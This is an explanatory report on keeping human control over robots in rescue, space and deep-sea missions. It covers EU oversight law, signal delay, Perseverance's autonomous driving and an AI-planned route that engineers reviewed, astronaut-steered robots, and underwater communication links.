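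Keeping a person in charge can also make responsibility less fair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which people blamed a human who had only limited control over an automated system. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The 2021 framework could easily create one. It makes the human authority responsible for the mission, including situations the robot fails to report. Suppose an operator is steering one robot when another sends a triage request with a suggested choice. The operator has 15 seconds, sees one blurred picture and clicks "confirm". The log will show that a human decided, although the robot's software effectively made the choice.

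This is a serious objection to nominal supervision, but not to human control itself. A team can reduce the problem by recording what the operator saw, how long they had to decide and what they clicked. If the robot never reported the dilemma, investigators should first question those who built and approved its detector. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that holding people responsible when they lacked the necessary knowledge or opportunity may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

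Operators have their own duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. An operator who agrees to supervise six robots over a failing radio link may share the blame for any resulting harm. But blaming the operator is fair only if the designers made such a check possible and the operator was free to refuse.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training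 and authority.

These articles ensure that people can intervene, but they don't reserve triage or any other rescue decision for a person. A fire service that wants to reserve such decisions has to write its own rule. A stop command also cannot reach a robot in a dead zone.

The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff, so organisations that previously had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI now only have to take measures to support this. This makes the tracing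 condition less likely to be met, because it depends on somebody understanding the machine.

AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component. Under the amended Act, software has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a robot more efficient or convenient has no such function. A monitor that stops the robot before it hits somebody probably does, so the robot's monitoring components may face stricter rules than the components that drive it.

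Whether Article 14 binds a manufacturer directly also depends on which section of the Act's Annex I lists the relevant product law. For products under Section A, the Act applies together with the product law. Products under Section B, including drones, mostly follow their own laws, which are to adopt corresponding requirements later. Machinery was in Section A when the Act passed in 2024, but the 2026 law also amends the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers of ground robots need to check the amended versions of both the Act and the Regulation.

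The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Its software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions. These requirements clearly cover a robot that learns during a mission, but it is less clear whether they cover one whose model no longer changes in use. In a collapsed building, a team may be able to define only the outer boundary of the movement space, since nobody knows what is inside.

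Neither law has a category for hostile environments, so each type of robot raises its own questions.

| Robot | Machinery Regulation | High-risk rules of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot for a fire service | Generally covers it, but exempts machines built specially for military or police purposes | Probably apply if it ranks injured people, because Annex III lists emergency patient triage; otherwise depend mainly on its safety functions |
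| Robot for a nuclear plant | Exempts it if compliance could undermine the plant's nuclear safety | Contain no general exemption for nuclear sites |
| Undersea robot | Exempts seagoing vessels and means of transport on water, but an inspection robot may be neither | Depend mainly on its safety functions |
| Planetary rover | Has no provisions for machines that work in space | May not apply, because the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research |

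Where these laws do not apply, the mission's written rules have to state which decisions need a person and should name that person.

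## Space missions: control under signal delay

A stop command from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so operators cannot save a rover that is about to slide into a hole. They have to exercise most of their control before the rover moves, by deciding where it may go and what it may do on its own.

### Which control modes fail first

Beyerer and colleagues draw on the space agencies' 2018 report to describe how signal delay limits human control. With a delay of milliseconds and enough bandwidth, every control mode is possible, from haptic telepresence to full autonomy. As the delay grows and bandwidth shrinks, modes that need continuous commands no longer work, but a person can still supervise the robot. Once the delay reaches hours, only full autonomy is possible.

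As signal delay grows, haptic telepresence fails first because the operator's hand is part of the control loop. When the gripper touches a rock, the hand controller should push back at once. If the push comes half a second late, the operator has already pressed harder and then overcorrects, and the arm may start to swing back and forth. Direct driving tolerates a longer delay because a slow vehicle does not get far before the next picture arrives. Soviet operators drove two Lunokhod rovers across the Moon this way in the 1970s.

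William Ferrell's *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965) showed how people cope with delay. His participants used a simple manipulator that responded between one and about three seconds late. They stopped steering continuously and instead made one movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next. This strategy, called move-and-wait, prevents overcorrection, but the operator must wait for a full round trip of the signal with every movement.

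The shortest possible round-trip time for a signal is twice the distance divided by the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second. The last column of the table shows the time that move-and-wait would add to a 246-metre drive if an operator advanced 15 metres at a time and waited for new pictures after each of the 17 steps.

| Place | Distance from Earth | Round trip | Total waiting time for 17 steps |
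|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, average | 384,400 km | 2.6 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | 54.6 million km | 6.1 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Mars, average | 225 million km | 25 minutes | 7.1 hours |
| Mars, farthest | 401 million km | 45 minutes | 12.6 hours |

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December 2025, when Mars was about 362 million kilometres away. Move-and-wait control would have added more than 11 hours of waiting. That figure is a minimum because it excludes processing time and the hours without a radio link.

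On the Moon, signal delay hardly matters for driving, but it adds up when a robot manipulates objects. A repair that takes 200 small movements would involve more than eight minutes of waiting. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967 as a remedy, in which a single command for the whole task would replace those 200.

A robot that can stop and wait does not need full autonomy, even with a signal delay of hours. The Mars team typically sees the results of a drive only after it is over, but it still sets the rover's tasks, an arrangement called supervisory control. A landing cannot be paused, so even a delay of minutes rules out any help. Perseverance's descent in February 2021 took about seven minutes, while its signals took more than eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the rover was already on the ground when engineers learned that the descent had begun. Designers should therefore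 compare the delay with how long the robot can safely wait, which may differ between phases of the same mission.

### A working day on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates the Perseverance rover, which looks for traces of ancient life and collects rock samples. Engineers there plan the rover's activities one day at a time. They study pictures of the terrain and data on the rover's state, then sketch a route as a series of waypoints, places where the rover takes up new instructions. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. The engineers send the plan from Earth through NASA's network of large antennas, the rover carries it out, and they use the results to make the next plan.

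Once the Perseverance rover starts driving, it navigates without human help. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes how its navigation software detects hazards up to 15 metres ahead, chooses a path and steers the wheels. The software compares the ground under each wheel, evaluates different routes and follows limits people have set on where the rover may drive. Earlier rovers could also avoid obstacles, but not ones that stood close together.

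According to NASA, the rover's self-driving system, AutoNav, detects large rocks and steep slopes very well but does not detect sand. Planners therefore mark sandy areas on the rover's map as keep-out zones. Sand can end a mission. The Spirit rover got stuck in it in 2009 and never got free.

A keep-out zone works only if the rover can locate itself accurately on the map. If its position error grew by 2 percent of the distance driven, it would be off by 10 metres after 500 metres and could enter the zone. Mars has no satellite navigation, so the rover used to depend on people to correct its position. Newer software lets it make the correction itself during a drive by comparing its surroundings with maps made from orbit.

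Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* describes two systems that also let the rover make some scientific and scheduling decisions. AEGIS picks targets for the SuperCam instrument from wide-angle pictures, and the onboard planner schedules activities to save energy. Scientists still set AEGIS's criteria. If it picks an uninteresting rock, the mission loses only a measurement, so target selection is a good candidate for autonomy.

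None of these onboard functions has to learn on Mars, and most of them do not use learned models at all.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Learned or programmed |
|---|---|---|
| Where to explore and what to sample | Science team | Made by people |
| Waypoints | Human planners, except in two tests | Made by people; learned model in the tests |
| Keep-out zones | Human planners | Made by people |
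| Path between waypoints | AutoNav | Programmed |
| Position on the map | Onboard localisation | Programmed |
| Some SuperCam targets | AEGIS | Programmed, with scientists' criteria |
| Timing of planned activities | Onboard planner | Programmed |

By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), it used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 percent of that distance. The figure for Spirit and Opportunity was about 5 percent. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that the farthest any earlier rover had driven with such software was 2.4 kilometres in total. Perseverance has now driven about 17 times as far with it.

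The 90 percent figure covers only the short-range work of judging the ground. People chose nearly all the waypoints, so the rover as a whole is not 90 percent autonomous. In the four-function model of Parasuraman and his colleagues, the rover does almost all of the perceiving and acting during a drive, but people make the larger decisions.

Autonomous navigation let Perseverance cross a field of boulders about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time that other NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. Planners mapped the general route and left the details to the rover's navigation software, AutoNav. Autonomy also lets the rover keep working on weekends and holidays, when nobody on Earth writes new plans. Early in the mission, it covered 509.75 metres over three Martian days without intervention from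 the ground. NASA says such a drive is harder than three separate ones because of its uncertainty and complexity.

The Perseverance team does not use all the autonomy available to it. When Mars passes behind the Sun, radio contact becomes unreliable for weeks. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed A Marathon On Mars* reports that the rover had not moved for a month for this reason. The 2021 rule, read literally, would have let it keep driving. Parking it was probably wiser because the team lost only time, while driving risked getting the rover stuck in sand and losing it for good.

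### Learned suggestions and programmed checks

A rover that avoids every doubtful path will not get stuck on a rock, but it may never reach its goal. This was a serious problem for Perseverance because rocks cover up to 15 to 20 percent of the ground in parts of Jezero Crater, its landing site. The software on the earlier rovers treated each obstacle as larger by the rover's radius. If this radius is 1.5 metres and two small rocks lie 2 metres apart, the enlarged rocks overlap and the software finds no way between them, even if the rover could safely drive with one rock between its wheels.

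*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) describes ACE, the programmed check that Perseverance uses instead. ACE calculates where the wheels would stand and whether the rover would have enough clearance above the ground, rather than enlarging the obstacles. This lets the rover take more of the safe paths.

ACE needs a lot of computing because it examines dozens of rover positions on each of hundreds of possible paths. The navigation software therefore sorts the paths first and checks the most promising ones. On difficult ground, many of these paths fail the check. If the software needs more than about 275 checks in one planning cycle, the rover may have to stop while it keeps computing, which the engineers call "overthinking".

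Machine learning can help sort the paths. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) adds a learned classifier that predicts which paths are likely to fail, so the software can move them down the list. ACE still has to approve a path before the rover takes it, so a classifier mistake may lose time or lead to a longer route, but it cannot make ACE accept a path it would otherwise reject. *MLNav* (2022) developed the idea further and reported about a tenfold reduction in collision checks in simulations using real Martian terrain data. The results are promising, but both studies were done in simulation and don't show that the approach has worked on Mars.

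This is a practical version of the independent software check in the 2021 framework. It suits a rover especially well because nobody can step in during the drive. Its weakness is that ACE evaluates only the shape of the terrain, so a flat patch of deep sand passes the check however good the learned classifier is.

### A generative model plans two drives

In December 2025, JPL tested whether a learned model could choose waypoints for the Perseverance rover in place of human planners. The model chose them on Earth before the drives, so the test automated part of the planners' job without changing what the rover itself decided. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the resulting drives as the first on another world planned by artificial intelligence.

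The engineers used Claude, a generative model from Anthropic that can interpret images, and gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and terrain-slope data. It then joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised its draft and revised it. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

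JPL ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. Engineers used the simulation to predict the rover's positions along the route and look for hazards. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. During the drives, AutoNav still chose the exact path between the waypoints. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

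The two accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL says the model planned the route without input from human planners, using the same pictures and data they use. According to Anthropic, however, the model had not seen the pictures from the rover's own cameras. These gave the engineers a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and they divided the route there more finely than the model had. JPL may be describing only the first draft. Anthropic's account is more convincing on this point, since the company has no obvious reason to invent a shortcoming of its own product.

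That correction is the most informative part of the test. A simulation can reveal sand only if its map includes the sand, and AutoNav does not detect sand. The human reviewers had information that the model lacked, so they could correct the plan rather than just approve it. If they had looked only at the model's pictures, they might have missed the same details. A team that adopts this method should therefore make sure its reviewers have independent evidence, or give the model the missing pictures and check what other information it lacks.

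The arrangement corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale, at which the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. This is reasonable for a first test, particularly because signal delay does not hinder the review. Everyone who has to check the plan is on Earth, and a rover on firm ground can wait another hour for a better plan.

There is still little evidence that the model plans routes well. The two drives together covered 456 metres, or about 1 percent of the rover's total distance by October 2026. Neither account compares the model's route with one a human planner drew independently for the same ground. The engineers estimate that the method could halve route-planning time, but this is a forecast, and Anthropic has an interest in publishing it.

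Anthropic also lists less time spent on training as a benefit. But Bainbridge's argument suggests that planners will probably need more deliberate practice as the model improves, because those who rarely draw a route may become worse at spotting the sand ripples that the model missed. JPL has not handed over route planning. In its October 2026 account of the distance record, JPL writes that rover planners on Earth select the waypoints.

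### Astronauts close enough to steer

An astronaut in orbit around Mars could steer a robot on the surface almost immediately, while an operator on Earth would have to wait up to 45 minutes for a response. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency (ESA) have rehearsed this arrangement with astronauts on the International Space Station and robots on a mock Martian landscape near Munich. The signals pass through relay satellites. A round trip through one in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes almost half a second at the speed of light, and the equipment adds further delay.

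In the METERON SUPVIS Justin experiments of 2017 and 2018, astronauts could give a humanoid robot, Rollin' Justin, only task-level commands. They used a tablet that showed actions suited to the current situation, such as inspecting a solar panel. The robot worked out the movements itself. This approach, called supervisory control, would also tolerate a longer delay.

The later Surface Avatar experiments, which began in 2022, let the astronaut choose how much to leave to the robot, an approach DLR (2023) calls scalable autonomy. In the 2023 session, Frank Rubio commanded three robots and completed all his tasks in two hours, including installing a seismic sensor with Rollin' Justin. *Everything Is Awesome If You Are Part of a (Robotic) Team*, a conference abstract by the team (von Dombrowski, Maurer and colleagues, 2024), presents preliminary insights from the first such collaboration with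 several robots.

The final session took place on 24 July 2025. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) describes how Jonny Kim commanded four robots and used almost the whole range of control:

- Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, found sample containers and took them to a transfer station by itself.
- Rollin' Justin carried the containers to a lander. Kim controlled it with a mixture of direct teleoperation and pre-programmed commands, according to Space Daily (2025).
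- Kim steered the Interact rover by hand to pick up a container.
- He used a joystick and camera pictures to explore a cave with Bert, a small four-legged robot.

ESA compares the interface to a real-time strategy game. The astronaut can switch views, steer one robot directly and delegate tasks to the others. Kim finished all the tasks, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours. At the end, he shook hands with a DLR scientist through Rollin' Justin, which transmitted the force of the handshake in both directions. This showed that haptic control can work with a delay of more than a few milliseconds. DLR attributes this to methods that compensate for delay, so how much delay each control mode can tolerate depends partly on the software.

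The session also included a robot that learned during the mission. Before Bert was due to explore the cave, the team on Earth jammed one of its legs without warning the astronaut. Kim had Bert try different ways of walking and rated each one until the robot found a stable gait on three legs. This is reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns to choose those that earn better ratings.

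A short delay helps with this kind of training. If Bert had needed 20 attempts, and the trainer had to see each one before starting the next, the signal delay would have added about ten seconds in total from orbit, compared with more than eight hours from Earth with Mars at its average distance. The setting also suited trial and error, because a small robot that falls over on flat ground can usually try again.

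Kim then steered Bert through the cave by hand. This fits the advice to give a newly learned skill little autonomy at first, though DLR does not say that he did so because the gait was new. His choice also shows why a team should vary autonomy by function. The robot's learned controller kept it upright while the astronaut decided where it went.

The evidence does not fully support the statement by DLR's institute director, after the session, that the team had met all the technical requirements for controlling complex robotic missions on Mars. The robots worked at a prepared site on Earth, where somebody could walk over and pick them up, and ESA says its engineers designed the sample tubes to stay upright. Each session had one astronaut, and the published accounts report completed tasks but do not compare modes. The sessions show convincingly that one person with little training can run several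 robots in different modes over this link, but not which choice of modes works best or how often the astronaut chose badly.

An astronaut near Mars would also be cut off from the experts on Earth. DLR therefore tested a chatbot, Neal AI, that answered Kim's questions about the robots and the controls. Such a chatbot could shorten the wait for routine information, but an astronaut who cannot reach the experts has nobody to correct a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

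### Learned controllers in orbit

Until recently, the controllers that moved spacecraft and space robots were almost entirely programmed. In 2025, three groups tested learned controllers in orbit, with different safeguards.

Two of the tests used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone describe the more cautious approach in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (2025). A programmed solver normally starts with a rough guess at a flight path and improves it step by step until the path meets all the constraints, such as keeping away from obstacles. The researchers trained a neural network to supply a better first guess. This cut the number of steps the solver needed by about half for obstacles like those in the training data, and by 60 percent for flights that included rotation.

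As in the rover study, the safeguard is that the learned part only makes a suggestion and the solver still enforces the constraints. A poor suggestion should slow the computation without making the robot less safe. But a robot that has to avoid a moving object may not have time for a slower computation, so the solver also needs a safe response for when it runs out of time.

The US Naval Research Laboratory went further on 27 May 2025, when a network trained by reinforcement learning directly controlled Astrobee's motion. Engineers had trained the network in simulation with many target positions and mass distributions so that it would cope with differences between the simulation and the real robot. Safety here depended more on earlier tests and on the setting, since Astrobee is small and slow and the crew can reach it.

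On 30 October 2025, the University of Würzburg tested a learned controller on a whole spacecraft, its small satellite InnoCube. The controller, a network that had also learned in simulation, turned the satellite to a target orientation during a pass of about nine minutes over the ground station. Pointing the wrong way for a few minutes usually does a satellite little harm, provided that a conventional controller can take over again.

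In all three tests, the training took place on Earth, so the engineers could examine a fixed version before using it. The tests were also close enough to Earth for people to respond within minutes. A probe near Jupiter would have to detect a failed manoeuvre and return to its older controller by itself, because its report of the failure would take more than half an hour to reach Earth.

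## Deep-sea missions: control through a cable, through sound, or not at all

A command sent by sound from a ship takes 2.7 seconds to reach a robot 4,000 metres below, and the round trip takes 5.3 seconds. A radio signal goes to the Moon and back in half that time. A cable removes the delay but ties the robot to a ship. A robot with no link can rely only on its software and the orders it received before the dive. In the deep sea, the link therefore limits how much control a person can keep, however competent the robot is.

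### Why radio fails and what replaces it

Salt water conducts electricity, so a radio wave passing through it creates electric currents that turn the wave's energy into heat. In ordinary sea water, the wave loses 63 percent of its strength over a distance of roughly 250 metres divided by the square root of its frequency in hertz. At 1 megahertz this distance is 25 centimetres, and almost nothing remains of the wave after two metres. A wave at 10 kilohertz travels ten times as far but carries very little data and needs a large antenna.

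Sound travels much farther through water, but only at about 1,500 metres per second. Phung, Billings and colleagues write in *A Shared Autonomy System for Precise and Efficient Remote Underwater Manipulation* that direct control of a robot arm normally requires a delay of less than about 0.4 seconds. A sound signal can make the round trip in that time only if the robot is within about 300 metres.

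Sound also carries little data. Phung and colleagues give the example of an acoustic modem that transmits 5.3 kilobits per second, though rates vary with distance and noise. The table shows how long such a modem would take to send different kinds of data, not counting the sound's travel time. The video figures come from *Towards Automated Sample Collection and Return in Extreme Underwater Environments* (Billings, Pizarro and colleagues, 2021), which estimates the minimum video a pilot needs from one camera.

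| Message | Size | Sending time |
|---|---|---|
| Task command of 30 characters | 0.24 kilobits | 0.05 seconds |
| One compressed frame of low-resolution video | 80 kilobits | 15 seconds |
| Updated picture of the work area for a remote operator | 265 kilobits | 50 seconds |
| One second of compressed low-resolution video | 800 kilobits | 2.5 minutes |

An acoustic link could just carry the signals to and from the arm, which need only 4.3 kilobits per second at the lowest rate that Billings and colleagues give. But the pilot would be steering without live pictures.

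Light travels much faster than sound and carries more data, but it only works over short distances underwater. *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* (2026) gives a rate of 4 to 10 megabits per second over 20 to 30 metres, if the two ends of the link point at each other and the water is clear. This is enough for live video near a dock.

| Link | Control it allows | Main restriction |
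|---|---|---|
| Cable | Live teleoperation with several cameras | The robot drags the cable and usually needs a ship |
| Light | Live teleoperation nearby | A few tens of metres of clear water |
| Sound | Task commands, short reports and an occasional picture | Delay and low capacity |
| None | Orders given before the dive | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Undersea manipulation, the work that led Sheridan and Verplank to their ten-level scale, still relies mainly on cables. SuBastian, a large remotely operated vehicle, receives power and commands through an armoured cable from its ship. It can work for as long as the ship stays, but only within 500 metres of it horizontally.

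Nereid Under Ice, a hybrid vehicle, carries its own batteries and trails an optical fibre about as thick as a hair. The fibre lets it work up to 20 kilometres from the ship, and it can also run without the fibre. The trade-off is a weaker arm and only six to eight hours of power. This kind of hybrid suits variable autonomy because a pilot can steer it while the fibre is intact and let it travel alone when the fibre would get in the way.

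### An inspection with nobody to ask

The working group's earlier report, *Retten, schützen, erkunden* (Plattform Lernende Systeme), describes a cable-free robot that inspects the foundations of an offshore wind farm. A control centre sends it mission data while it sits in a seabed dock, or a ship launches it nearby. From then on it works on its own, finding its way by known features such as pipelines, avoiding obstacles, updating its map and planning the inspection in detail when it arrives.

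In the scenario, if the robot finds damage it cannot repair, it or the staff can call in specialised vehicles or even divers. After the mission, the robot uploads its data at the dock and learns from them while it waits there. People have contact with it only at certain moments.

Beyerer and colleagues compare this robot with a rescue robot. The rescue robot can have a narrow set of skills because it supports people in a few clearly defined tasks, and they do the rest. The cable-free robot needs high autonomy and broader skills because it has to cope with whatever it meets.

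To see how much the link matters, suppose a mission involves ten problems and the robot has a 95 percent chance of solving each one. Without a link, it solves all ten in about 60 percent of missions. With a link to an operator who can solve nine out of ten of the problems the robot fails at, the figure rises to about 95 percent. To do as well alone, the robot would need a 99.5 percent chance of solving each problem.

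The team can also give the robot a simpler task. Billings and colleagues note that autonomous vehicles had surveyed the water under ice for nearly 50 years, long before anyone had robots with broad skills. A vehicle needs few skills to follow a set course and keep its distance from everything. A robot with a poor communication link therefore needs broad skills only if its task is also broad, and inspecting a damaged foundation up close is a much broader task than mapping open water.

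In 2019, the working group expected its scenario to become feasible within about four to six years, or by 2025. At least one recent project had not achieved it. In the 2026 docking study, the resident vehicle had its own cable, and the station needed constant external power to operate for days instead of hours.

### Automated sampling in an undersea volcano

In November 2019, Billings and colleagues used Nereid Under Ice to collect samples in the Kolumbo and Santorini craters off Greece, at depths between 240 and 501 metres. They wanted to automate the vehicle's arm because a future robot in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa could not wait roughly an hour for each reply from Earth.

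The vehicle settled on the seabed. A pair of cameras measured the work area in three dimensions, and a camera on the arm's wrist located the tools. The operator marked a spot, the software planned a path for the arm, and a display showed the planned movement. The arm moved only after the operator confirmed the plan. This procedure worked several times with a suction hose that collected microbes from the sediment.

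The same system failed at the harder task of picking up a tool and putting it down again, which requires the gripper to be in exactly the right place. One shoulder joint stopped about 8 degrees from its commanded position. With the arm fully extended to 1.3 metres, that error moves the gripper about 18 centimetres. The software relied on the arm's own controller to reach the commanded position and did not correct the difference. On a test rig on land, the average position error had been 1.2 centimetres.

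This failure shows why a robot's competence analysis has to include its hardware. The plan was sound, and the arm had the right skill on the rig. Comparing the commanded and actual joint positions would have revealed the problem before the gripper reached for a tool.

Visibility also affected how well the cameras could model the seabed. In clear water off Costa Rica, they had produced a detailed model. At Kolumbo, floating particles and smooth microbial mats meant the model captured little of the seabed, although the vehicle's own edges were still visible. If the robot stirs up mud, it may have to wait for the water to clear, which is harmless on the seabed as long as the battery lasts.

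The trials tested automated movement but not independence from the cable, because all the image processing ran on a computer aboard the ship, which received the pictures through the fibre. Billings and colleagues estimate that if the software ran on the vehicle, an operator could send it language commands at about 17.5 bytes per second and follow the work through pictures and data sent back at 3 to 30 kilobytes per second. Even 3 kilobytes per second is more than four times what the acoustic modem can carry. The system would therefore suit a satellite link much better than an acoustic one, unless the operator accepted fewer pictures.

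### Directing an arm from the shore

A later system, SHARC, lets people on land direct the same arm. *Enhancing scientific exploration of the deep sea through shared autonomy* (Phung, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 expedition off California on which scientists in Chicago, Boston and Woods Hole used SHARC to direct the arm at a depth of more than 1,000 metres. They held an X-ray sensor against the seabed to measure its chemical elements. The sensor has to touch the sediment because water absorbs X-rays, but pressing too hard could damage the sensor. They measured more iron in a microbial mat than around it, so they sampled the mat with a push core, a tube that the arm presses into the sediment.

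With SHARC, a person interprets the scene, chooses the goal and plans the task, while the robot works out how to move each joint and avoid obstacles. Users give commands by speech, hand gestures or mouse, and see the planned movement in a three-dimensional model before the arm carries it out. Several people can plan at once, but only one "science operator" can make the arm move. Its developers call this shared autonomy, although it is closer to supervisory control than to shared control.

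Phung and colleagues then tested SHARC in a laboratory with 23 volunteers, six of them experienced pilots. The volunteers used an identical arm in air to put a wooden block in a basket and press a push core into a paper target. Some used SHARC with a virtual-reality headset, some the pilots' conventional controller, and some both. The researchers reduced the frame rate from 10 images per second to one every 10 seconds to imitate a low-bandwidth connection.

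At one picture every 10 seconds, pilots took twice as long with the conventional controller as with SHARC, and novices took 7.6 times as long. These figures compare expected times, meaning the average time divided by the success rate. Nine of the 14 people who used the conventional controller crashed the arm at least once, while only one person did with SHARC. When pictures were infrequent, everyone using the conventional controller fell back on move-and-wait, as Ferrell's participants had.

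At 10 frames per second, SHARC had no clear advantage. The table lists the expected times for the block task at this frame rate, at the start and end of the test.

| Group | First trial | Last trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots, conventional controller | 195 s | 73 s |
| Pilots, SHARC | 184 s | 107 s |
| Novices, conventional controller | 244 s | 129 s |
| Novices, SHARC | 155 s | 119 s |

After some practice, pilots with direct control were the fastest group. The groups had only five to nine members, so the exact times are uncertain, but the pattern supports variable autonomy. A trained pilot with live video can steer directly, but should hand the movement to the software when the connection gets worse. In this test, SHARC was clearly faster than direct control when the video slowed to one frame every two seconds. A team could use a threshold like this to decide when to switch, so the robot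 would not have to judge its own competence.

Conditions were easier in the laboratory than at sea. The sandbox stayed still, the air was clear, and a depth camera produced a model about as good as one from an underwater camera in good light. Even so, objects in the model were up to 3 centimetres out of place, and half the people using SHARC checked the ordinary camera pictures to allow for this. The model would probably be less useful at a muddy site.

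The test also did not fully reproduce the conditions of an acoustic link. At full ocean depth, an acoustic update could take up to a minute, six times the longest interval in the experiment. Phung and colleagues say that the work area would have to stay almost unchanged in the meantime. On the expedition, too, the software ran on the ship. The satellite link let scientists stay at home, but the ship still needed the cable to the seabed.

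### Moving a simulated arm first

The European project DexROV dealt differently with the delay of a satellite link. According to the project plan published by CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, the vehicle builds a model of its surroundings, and the operator on land works in a simulation based on it. The operator wears a device on the arm and hand that pushes back when the simulated hand touches something. Because the simulation runs on land, it reacts without delay. Software then turns what the operator did into small actions the vehicle can carry out by itself.

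Space Applications Services' *Trials at sea for DexROV* (2017) reports a two-week campaign in which the partners tested a link between Zaventem in Belgium and Marseille. According to the project's own account on CORDIS, the final trials in June 2018 showed that people could supervise skilled manipulation from a distant control centre despite the delay, but the commercial potential of the whole system still needed confirmation.

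The weakness of this method is that the operator feels the simulated valve instead of the real one. If the real valve has rusted solid, the simulated one may still turn easily, and the operator will learn of the difference too late to react. The vehicle therefore has to handle the first moments of contact itself. Simetti, Wanderlingh and Casalino (2021), in *Underwater Intervention with Remote Supervision via Satellite Communication*, describe a controller that does this by measuring the force on the arm and letting the arm give way if it hits something unexpectedly. The controller also keeps the joints within their limits and the arm behind virtual walls. They tested it on turning a valve.

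### What the robots have learned so far

In the Nereid Under Ice and SHARC trials, learned models interpreted people's words and programmed planners moved the arm. SHARC's language model was trained on 308 more example commands than its predecessor. SHARC's speech recogniser sometimes transcribed "push core" as "push cart", but the operator can catch this mistake because the display shows the planned movement before the arm moves.

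Learned perception played a smaller part. Billings and colleagues had trained a network to find tool handles in camera images. It gave promising results on recordings but was not ready for the field trials, so they attached printed markers to the tools instead. Markers work well on equipment the robot brings along, but nobody can attach them to everything on an unknown seabed.

Researchers disagree about how far robots can already do such work alone. *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (2023) claims that fully autonomous underwater manipulation had succeeded only in test tanks and structured surroundings. But Billings and colleagues mention a Japanese vehicle that collected shells from the seabed by itself in 2019. It picked them up by suction, so the 2023 claim may still hold for tasks that require grasping.

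Some recent work uses new scene models to help the operator rather than replace them. *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026) combines a changing view of a three-dimensional model with vibrations on the operator's skin, for steering through tight spaces such as flooded industrial plants. It measures activity in the front of the brain to gauge the operator's mental effort under severe delay. Such an aid could make a poor channel easier to work with, but it can't help when the robot has no link to an operator.

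### When the link is lost

A robot that loses contact cannot receive instructions, so the people planning the dive have to choose beforehand from four basic responses.

| Response | When it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The robot rests on the seabed and the link will probably return | The battery runs low or a current carries the robot away |
| Surface | Open water, since radio and satellite navigation work again at the top | There is ice, rock or a ship overhead |
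| Continue | A survey along a route that people have checked | The fault that broke the link has also damaged the robot |
| Abort and return | The robot knows the way to its dock or ship | It has lost its position or used too much power |

Planners should assign a response to each part of the route, because a response that is safe in one place can be dangerous in another. In the Kolumbo crater, for example, Nereid Under Ice photographed an overhanging wall of lava, and a vehicle that rose straight up from beneath it would have hit the rock. Planners should also give "hold" a time limit, so that the robot leaves while it still has enough power to reach the dock, plus a reserve for currents. If the dock is 5 kilometres away and the robot travels at 1 metre per second, the return takes 1.4 hours.

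They also have to define when a link counts as lost, because acoustic messages often fail to arrive. Suppose the ship sends one message per minute and 20 percent get lost at random. If the robot aborts after two missed messages in a row, it will do so needlessly about 15 times in eight hours. If it waits for five, it will abort needlessly in about one of every eight dives of that length. Real losses tend to come in clusters, for instance when a rock blocks the sound, so the robot may need to wait even longer.

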